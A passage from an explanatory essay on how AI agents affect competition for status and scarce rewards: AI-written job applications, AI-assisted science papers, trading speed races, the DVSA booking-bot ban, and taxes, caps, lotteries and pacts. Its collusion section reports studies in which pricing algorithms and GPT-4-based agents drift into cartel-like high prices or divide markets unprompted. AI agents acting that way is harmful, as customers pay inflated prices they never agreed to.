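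The participants were volunteers bargaining with their own colleagues, and the company was testing its own products. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

A bigger limitation for questions about status is that bargaining over a price divides a gain between two people, while two people who both want to come first have no similar gain to divide. Suppose the bicycle's owner would have accepted $20 and the buyer would have paid $80. At either $38 or $65, both are better off than without a sale, and the better agent only changes how they split the $60 gain.

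Help could also be unequal in hiring, where many employers now use AI to screen applications that applicants wrote with AI. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. If so, an applicant could lose to someone no better than her because that person used a different product. Opus bargained better than Haiku, but a favoured writing model might only produce applications that the screening software prefers, not better ones.

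### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on help that nearly everyone can get comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool that writes a letter with one click.

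| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered, per job | 12 | 17 |
| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs filled, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

The number of applications per job more than doubled, but employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application had less than half its former chance of success. This is close to what the contest model predicts. AI may not explain all of the change, because the mix of applicants changed too. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT's release and 21% afterwards.

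Employers had more applications to sort through and apparently ignored most of them. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes. The website could profit from the competition. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that free members could send 6 applications a month, while those who paid $8.95 could send 100 and use the writing tool.

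The simple contest model leaves out what employers used to learn about applicants from their cover letters. Economists call a demanding action a signal if more able people find it easier, so that taking it reveals ability. To measure this signal, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a letter scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more specific letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

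The average worker spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter, so a tool needed to save only a little time to destroy the letter's value as a signal. Letters from the website's own tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the tool's letters, those that took longer scored lower. By 2024, a clearly better letter was worth only about $15 to an applicant, and it no longer predicted whether she would do the job well.

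Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. In this simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers as a group end up about 4% worse off, even after counting the time they save on writing. Employers come out slightly ahead, because lower wages make up for getting less able workers. These simulated results describe an extreme case, since real employers still gave letters some weight.

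Equal help left the chances unchanged in the Tullock example because the contestants were equally good to begin with. When contestants differ in ability, giving everyone the same help reduces the advantage of those who needed it least. For example, an able worker who finds letters easy to write loses her advantage if a new tool makes writing just as easy for her rivals.

### People who changed nothing

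Cui and colleagues studied the same website during eight months of 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the new tool, so the researchers could compare people with and without access. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and the improvement was largest for people whose earlier letters were least specific. They may also have received slightly more callbacks (private messages from an employer), but this result was fragile.

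The link between a well-matched cover letter and a callback weakened by 52% once the tool was available. It also weakened for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. A worker who kept writing her own letters therefore lost much of the benefit her effort used to bring.

Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Ashlagi and colleagues with the same result. In the model, a firm that learns less from applications gives more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good at the work.

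If this pattern holds generally, automated help could make status more valuable. When anyone can produce an impressive letter, employers look for something harder to fake, such as an existing reputation. A principal who once cared only about getting work would then have a practical reason to care about her standing.

Research by Siddiq and Zhang, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests the opposite. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger credentials and reputations had a clear advantage in getting hired. That advantage shrank by 6.2% after ChatGPT's release and by 10.3% by early 2026. One explanation is that AI changed the work as well as the applications, so clients cared less about who did it. Both findings may be correct, because Cui and colleagues measured the first months after a letter-writing tool arrived, while Siddiq and Zhang measured a longer period in which AI could increasingly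 do the actual work.

It is also unclear how much the loss of the signal has hurt workers so far. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, the share of jobs completed or wages, but their data end five months after the tool's launch. The 5% fall in wages in Galdin and Silbert's simulation therefore remains a prediction.

### Whether the lost signal was worth having

A good cover letter can show that its writer is careful, or only that she grew up speaking English. If it shows care, able workers and employers both have reason to regret that letters count for less. But if it shows only that she is a native speaker, automated help removes an unfair obstacle, and the people who lose their advantage had no claim to it.

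There is evidence that automated help can benefit contestants without misleading the people who judge them, but also that it can make those judgments less accurate. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Wiles and colleagues gave jobseekers software that helped with their writing but didn't generate text. The software helped them get hired more often and at higher wages, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied with the people they hired. If it had mainly disguised bad workers, some of those employers should have been disappointed. The same paper reports a worse effect from generative AI, citing experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026). Screeners became 4 to 9% less accurate when applicants for jobs or investment had access to ChatGPT.

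The difference may depend on how much of the writing the software does. Correcting a jobseeker's grammar keeps her ideas and may make them easier to judge, but an employer learns little about her from a letter that AI wrote from the job advertisement. A field experiment that helps only some jobseekers can't show what would happen if everyone had help. Some of the extra hires may have displaced applicants who didn't have it.

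A worker's effort can still show to some extent in a letter drafted by AI. Most people who used the Freelancer.com tool sent its draft with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get the job when she spent longer than usual editing. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in her chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average chance for letters from the tool. She may have edited most carefully when she was well suited to the job, so editing may not explain the whole increase. Still, the finding gives an agent a reason to involve its principal in editing instead of sending many letters without her.

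### Scientific papers

Scientists compete for publication, and a paper's prose used to help editors and reviewers guess how good the research was. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024, usually before peer review. They looked for statistical traces of AI writing in the abstracts. They then compared each author's output after the first paper that showed these traces with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

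After adopting AI, authors posted more papers than the comparison group. The increase was 36% in a collection covering mathematics, physics and computer science; 53% in one covering biology; and 60% in one covering the social sciences, law and humanities. It was larger for authors whose names and institutions suggested they were not native English speakers. Depending on the collection, output rose by 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

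This is the strongest evidence that automated help lets people with a disadvantage compete. An able biologist in Seoul who needed weeks to write up her results in English can now spend those weeks on another experiment. Unlike extra effort in Tullock's contest, the extra papers need not be a waste, because other scientists can use a good paper whether or not it helped its author's career.

However, the prose became a worse guide to the quality of the research. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

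Reviewers and editors are worse off, because they have more papers to judge and have lost one quick way to judge them. Researchers who write good papers may suffer too, if their work is overlooked among polished but weak papers. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will fall back on authors' pedigrees and institutions. That would hurt many of the people who had gained from help with their English, much as reliance on reputation scores hurts new freelancers.

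The same researchers found that authors who adopted AI cited more books and more recent work, and didn't favour papers that were already famous. If AI search tools draw attention to good but obscure research, they could spread recognition more widely, even while AI writing makes research harder to judge by its style.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the increase in output. A scientist entering a productive period will post more papers anyway, and might start using AI at the same time. The method also misses authors who heavily edit what AI writes. The data stop in mid-2024, before the release of models that can do much more of the research themselves.

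### A fixed number of places

Journals can publish more papers, but some academic rewards are much closer to fixed in number. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the competition among research assistants for doctoral places. In economics especially, many graduates first spend a few years working for a professor, at lower pay than they could earn elsewhere, in the hope of a strong recommendation letter. AI makes them more productive, but in the model the number of doctoral places stays the same.

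Suppose 100 research assistants want 20 places, and 25 of them have a strong research record. If departments choose only from those 25, each has an 80% chance of admission. If AI then raises the number with equally strong records to 50, that chance falls to 40%. The average chance across all 100 assistants is 20% in both cases. The 25 who had strong records before AI can now expect only ten of the places, and the other ten go to people who could not have competed without it.

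Wang concludes that assistants may be worse off even though they get more done. Part of the benefit goes to professors, who get more research for their money. Some professors in the model respond by taking on many assistants and giving each little training. AI also allows what Wang calls "effort laundering," in which an assistant uses it to produce polished routine work without much thought. A professor who can no longer tell whether an assistant worked hard or used AI finds it harder to write an honest recommendation letter, so creative work that she has watched the assistant do becomes more important.

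The model contains no data on assistants, and its central result depends on assuming that the number of places doesn't increase. But such races clearly happen without AI. Wang cites figures from Card and DellaVigna on the five leading economics journals, where annual submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%, and the average paper became nearly three times as long. Software that drafts and checks papers makes it easier to meet such demands, and journals may respond by demanding more.

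### Races won by microseconds

Stock traders automated their contests long before chatbots, and some of these contests now depend almost entirely on speed. When news moves the price of one asset, offers to buy or sell related assets at the old price are briefly out of date. Trading firms' software races to accept those offers before the traders who made them can cancel. Everyone can see the news, so a firm can win without private information.

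Such races are hard to see in ordinary market records, which show completed trades but not failed attempts. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including those that arrived too late. They found 537 races a day for a typical large company's shares, or roughly one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of all trading in large companies' shares.

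The exchange gives the whole prize to the first message it processes, however small the lead, so even a tiny gain in speed is worth paying for. Firms have built microwave links between cities and rented rooftops close to exchanges, and in about a decade the races went from being measured in thousandths of a second to millionths or even billionths. In about 4% of races, though, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, and won because the exchange's computers happened to process it sooner.

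Each race was worth only about £2 on average, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is rough because it applies nine weeks of British data to very different markets. Under other assumptions, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts. Much of their profit came from slower firms, whose offers they accepted before those firms could cancel them. Anyone who offers to trade has to allow for the risk of being too slow to cancel, and so offers everybody a slightly worse price. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that without the races, investors would pay 17% less for being able to trade immediately. The amount is too small for an ordinary saver to notice, but large investors trade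 enough for it to matter.

Automation itself has been good for investors overall. Trading costs fell considerably as computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The later speed races added a cost, but trading was still cheaper than under the old system. Unlike extra effort on job applications or scientific papers, the extra effort in these races is hard to defend as useful to anybody else, because investors gain nothing when a trade happens five millionths of a second sooner.

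Aquilina and colleagues measured the value of the prizes but not what firms spent to win them, so their figures don't show how much of the $5 billion was wasted. The fastest firms kept most of the money as profit if they spent little, but they may have kept much less if they matched each other's spending on cables and engineers, as contestants do in Tullock's model. Investors bear the cost in both cases.

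## Whether rules or agreements between agents can end the race

A trading firm that gave up on faster cables, or an applicant who gave up her agent, would lose to rivals, so all the contestants have to hold back at once. A government or whoever runs the contest could make a rule requiring this, or the contestants could agree to it among themselves.

### Taxing the effort

Frank's remedy is a progressive consumption tax. People would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference, which is what they spent. In an article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Research Scholar Robert Frank argues in favor of a consumption tax* (2015), he says the rate would start low and rise steadily with taxable consumption. He thinks high taxes on income discourage saving, while high taxes on consumption encourage it.

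Suppose the tax rate on a family's last dollars of spending is 50%. An extension that costs $200,000 to build then costs the family $300,000, so it may settle for a smaller one. If the neighbours face the same rate, they will probably build less too, and nobody has to drop down the ranking. Frank argues that taxing such spending no more endorses envy than charging polluters endorses pollution. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's result supports him, since in many cases a government that disapproved of the wish for standing would set similar tax rates to one that did not.

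In Tullock's contest, a tax on effort benefits the contestants only if the government returns the revenue or spends it on something they value. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and effort costs 1 per unit. A tax of 1 per unit cuts each contestant's effort from 25 units to 12.5, but each still pays 25, half of it in tax, and nets 25, as before. A refund of 12.5 each would raise each contestant's net gain to 37.5.

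Frank suggests spending the money on public education, medical research and the inspection of cargo containers. His critics doubt that governments would spend it so well, and question his assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. That assumption matters a great deal because, as Frank himself observes, two countries would have no arms race if they cared as much about relative living standards as about relative armaments. There is little practical evidence to settle the dispute. India introduced a tax on personal spending in 1957, on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor, but few people paid it and the government later dropped it.

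A tax on household spending would also barely affect an AI agent that can write a sixtieth application for almost nothing, but a fee for each application would make a difference. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect websites to respond to floods of cheaply produced material with similar charges, such as a fee for each post. They mention that Cloudflare, which manages internet traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages. But £5 per application means more to someone out of work than to someone with a job, and a jobs website that kept the fees would profit from the race.

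### Limiting entries

A cap avoids the question of what to do with the revenue. If the organiser of the two-person contest allowed each contestant only 5 units of effort, both would net 45. Organisers can rarely measure effort, though, so they usually limit the number of entries instead.

American work visas offer some evidence that this can work. Under the H-1B programme, employers compete for 85,000 visas a year for skilled foreign workers, and for years the government drew lots when they asked for more. It drew from all registrations, so a worker whom five employers had registered got five chances. For the 2025 fiscal year, DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the draw to one chance per person and introduced a passport requirement to identify people. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security.)

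*USCIS Updates for the Fiscal Year 2025 H-1B Cap Registration Process* reports that registrations fell from 758,994 to 470,342, and the average per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. These figures imply that about 445,000 people took part each year. The average person's chance of selection therefore hardly changed, but people with one employer no longer had a lower chance than people with five. Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations* reports that registrations for people who had more than one fell from 408,891 to 47,314.

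Faegre Drinker's *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead* reports that a year later there were only 7,828 of these among 343,981 registrations. By then the government had raised the registration fee from $10 to $215, which may explain part of the second fall.

Few websites can ask every user for a passport, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring a login isn't enough, because someone can log in and then start an agent, or open another account after a ban. They describe "proof of personhood" systems, including one that scans people's irises, which show that each account belongs to a different human. Such systems could protect privacy, but they need mass adoption to make much difference.

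Even a perfect system of this kind would let an agent spend all night improving its principal's one permitted entry. A limit on entries helps most when the competition was mainly over the number of entries, as with the visas.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that keep taking scarce things, such as appointments, for well-resourced users. They suggest allocation caps, which limit how much each user can take, or priority queues, which serve some users before others. They haven't tested either. They also warn that rules that work for a few agents may fail for many, because agents can learn to get in first by flooding a system with messages.

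### Britain's ban on booking bots

Britain's driving tests, run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), are an example of a government banning automated help with a scarce appointment. Third parties, often using bots, had been taking test slots, and some learners paid up to eight times the standard fee, according to the National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*.

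Since 12 May 2026, learners have had to book and manage their own driving tests. The official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, states that "It's against the law to book a driving test for someone else" and prohibits "unofficial services that scan the driving test booking service for appointments". Learners may now change a booking twice, down from six times, and since June they can move a test only to a nearby centre. These limits make it harder to book any slot in the country and trade it for a better one.

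DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) gives the results so far:

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Median wait between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

More slots were open, but learners who took a test had typically waited longer. DVSA expected this because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. A bot that spots a cancelled slot helps its user and frees the user's later slot for someone else. By October the median wait had fallen slightly, to 10.3 weeks, according to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*.

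The ban doesn't explain all of the extra availability. DVSA had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners in July than a year earlier, and carried out more tests that month than in any other month on record. Availability was also rising before the ban. It was 5% in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025).

By 12 June, DVSA had suspended 4,034 online booking accounts for a year and cancelled 450 tests, according to driveJohnson's *DVSA announces major crackdown on driving test booking misuse across UK* (2026). Some of those accounts may have belonged to people who were only anxiously searching for a slot. Theory Test Pro's *Locked out* relays complaints of this kind, though it doesn't establish how many are true. DVSA introduced no extra identity checks when the ban began, according to its *Changes to the driving test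 booking rules* (2026). Learners only confirm that they are the person taking the test, and an AI agent using a learner's own account could presumably give the same confirmation.

The ban also excluded helpers who did no harm, such as driving instructors who booked their pupils' tests and planned their work around them. A friend may still help, but only with the learner present. DVSA now plans to let learners who need additional support appoint somebody to deal with it on their behalf. People who think an agent should treat its principal's wishes for status like any other wishes could fairly cite this as a warning, since a ban on agents is hardest on people who can't easily manage without one.

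Most importantly, the rule changes who may take part in the race but does not end it. DVSA releases a new week of appointments at 6am every Monday, and long queues form for them. Earlier slots appear whenever someone cancels and go to whoever happens to be looking.

### Removing the reward for being first

DVSA could instead collect requests for a day and draw lots. An agent that checked the website every second would then have no advantage over a learner who checked once, as long as each learner had only one entry.

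Lotteries can also limit competition over quality. Suppose an employer regards any application that took at least 5 units of effort as good enough, and draws lots between the two applicants who meet this standard. Each puts in 5 units for a chance worth 50, a net gain of 45. More effort would not improve that chance, and an applicant who did less would lose it. Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants by drawing lots among the applications its assessors judge good enough.

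In a lottery, an outstanding candidate may lose to an adequate one. This matters less if agents have made the applications so alike that judges can't tell who is outstanding. But a lottery doesn't help someone who wants rank for its own sake, because nobody would admire them more for winning a random draw.

Stock exchanges could remove the reward for speed without drawing lots. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied brief gaps between the prices of two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. As traders became much faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting it hardly changed.

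The paper proposes frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at a single price. If news made an old offer too cheap, the seller would usually have time to cancel it. If he didn't, the shares would go to the highest bidder instead of the fastest, so competition would push up the price he received.

If trades took place in auctions held every tenth of a second, a firm five millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only when news broke in the last five millionths of a second before an auction. That is one chance in 20,000, which would hardly justify the expense of a new cable. Investors would face a delay too short to notice. But exchanges make money by selling fast connections, so they may not want the race to end.

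### A pact between two agents

Contestants could also try to restrain themselves. Frank borrows from Coase the idea that people who harm each other can bargain for a better outcome if bargaining is easy. Ten job applicants can't easily do this, since they don't know one another and have no time to negotiate.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of finding people to deal with, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that everyone keeps to them. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and begin them long before a person would bother. In their example, an agent starts bargaining over a summer rental 18 months ahead.

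They also expect agents to make better markets practical, such as those that use deferred acceptance, a procedure the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant ranks the jobs and applies to her favourite. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the final matching, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got, and applicants can't gain by misstating their preferences. The procedure has been hard to use widely because people would have to rank far too many options, but an agent could do the ranking from a description of what its principal likes.

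This would spare employers a flood of applications from people who don't really want the job. It wouldn't stop applicants from competing to look good, because employers would still rank them. Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that agents will make people better off overall, and leave that question to future evidence.

The two contestants' agents could address the competition itself by agreeing that each will spend only 5. Both principals would then net 45 instead of 25. But if the rival keeps to the pact, the woman does best by spending about 17. She then wins 78% of the time and nets about 60, while he nets about 17. He has the same temptation, and if both give in, they end up netting 25 each again.

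The agents can have reason to keep the pact if the contest repeats. Suppose both will compete without limit forever once either breaks the pact. Breaking it then gains an agent's principal about 15 once and loses her 20 in every later contest. Cheating is therefore a mistake if each contest has at least a 43% chance of leading to another. The next table compares this case with two harder ones: a pair of principals who each put a weight of 1 on standing, and a group of ten applicants who agree to spend 1 each.

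| Pact | Keeping it | Breaking it | After it collapses | Chance of another contest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, spending 5 each | 45 | 60 | 25 | 43% |
| Two people with a = 1, spending 5 each | 45 | 105 | 12.5 | 65% |
| Ten people, spending 1 each | 9 | 49 | 1 | 83% |

The second row shows results as the principals themselves judge them, including their wish to be ahead. That wish makes a pact more valuable, because the unrestrained contest is worse, but it increases the temptation to cheat even more. An agent that gives no weight to a rival's losses should therefore find it easier to keep a truce. Defenders of the filter on spiteful wishes could add this advantage to their case.

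In the third row, job applicants need a very high chance of meeting again for their pact to hold, but most of them will never compete against the same nine people again. An eleventh applicant outside the pact could also spend about 22 and win two times out of three. Repetition is more likely to help neighbours or firms, who face the same rivals for years.

If the contest happens only once, the agents need a way to verify what each has done. Each principal could leave a deposit of 16 with a third party and lose it if her agent spends more than 5. Cheating would then bring in about 44, slightly less than keeping the pact. The third party would have to monitor effort, which is difficult when people work evenings at a desk. Monitoring may be easier when one AI company runs both agents and can record each one's computing use, though the principals could still do extra work themselves.

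### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to make a pact hold in a single contest without a deposit. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. For this contest, the woman could submit a program that spends 5 if the other program is identical to it and 25 otherwise.

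If the rival submits the same program as hers, both spend 5 and net 45. If he submits anything else, hers spends 25, and the most he can net is 25, so neither can gain by switching to another program. A promise to hold back becomes believable because the program's text contains both the promise and the penalty.

Requiring the programs to have identical text is fragile, since one extra space would restart the race. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld describes a program that instead simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so the program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain.

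Today's AI agents don't fit this theory neatly, because nobody can predict a language model's behaviour by reading its billions of numbers, as they could by reading a short program. An agent could show a rival its written instructions, but the rival would need proof that the agent was following them. The instructions might also include private information, such as the lowest salary its principal would accept. A trusted company could check both agents and reveal only whether they will keep the pact.

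### When a truce is a cartel

Repetition, verification and readable programs make agreements hold whatever their purpose. The same methods would work for two shops that wanted to keep their prices high. Agents that use them to save their principals from a wasteful race could also use them to help those principals take advantage of everybody else.

Software can learn to do this on its own. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price and had gained most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its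 own, and then both gradually raised them again. The same kind of retaliation holds the two applicants' pact together, but in this market it keeps prices higher for customers.

Evidence from real markets offers some support. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

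Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4-based agents set prices in a simulated market, and the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Lee and colleagues cite other research in which agents divided a market between them without being told to. A shopkeeper who tells her agent to think about long-term profit might therefore end up in something close to a cartel without having asked for one.

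One way to tell a useful truce from a cartel is to ask who benefited from the effort the truce saves. An employer loses nothing if job candidates agree not to buy expensive suits, but gets worse accountants if they agree not to study accounting. Customers also lose when two shops agree not to undercut each other, because they pay higher prices.

In 2010, the US Department of Justice accused Apple, Google and four other technology companies of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies avoided a bidding race, but their employees lost the offers it would have brought.

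In a rough calculation, the pact between two contestants cuts their total effort from 50 units to 10 and saves them 40. If each missing unit was worth 1.5 to the employer, he loses 60, which is more than the contestants save, so the pact does more harm than good. If the missing units were worth nothing to him, or were only more to read, the pact does him no harm and may help him. At 0.5 he loses 20, which is less than the contestants save, but he never agreed to the loss. In a case like that, he should have a say in the agreement or set the limit himself.

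Rules and agreements also have to be judged by who gets the prize once the race ends. If the fastest trading firms agreed to stop buying new equipment, they would save money but still profit at slower traders' expense, whereas a batch auction would pass most of that gain to investors. An agreement can also disadvantage newcomers who had no part in making it. Freelancers with excellent reputations might happily agree to limit everyone to three applications a week, because clients already know them.

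Two neighbours competing to have the larger house are probably the best candidates for a truce. Their extra effort benefits hardly anyone else, they will be rivals for years, and each can see what the other builds. Embarrassment may stop them, since proposing a truce means admitting to the race. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could ask sensitive questions for people under agreed rules of privacy, as when a job applicant wants to know about maternity leave without revealing why. The neighbours' agents could similarly find out whether both would like to stop, and reveal nothing if only one would. The neighbours would still have to agree on when to stop, and the one with the smaller house may want to extend it first.
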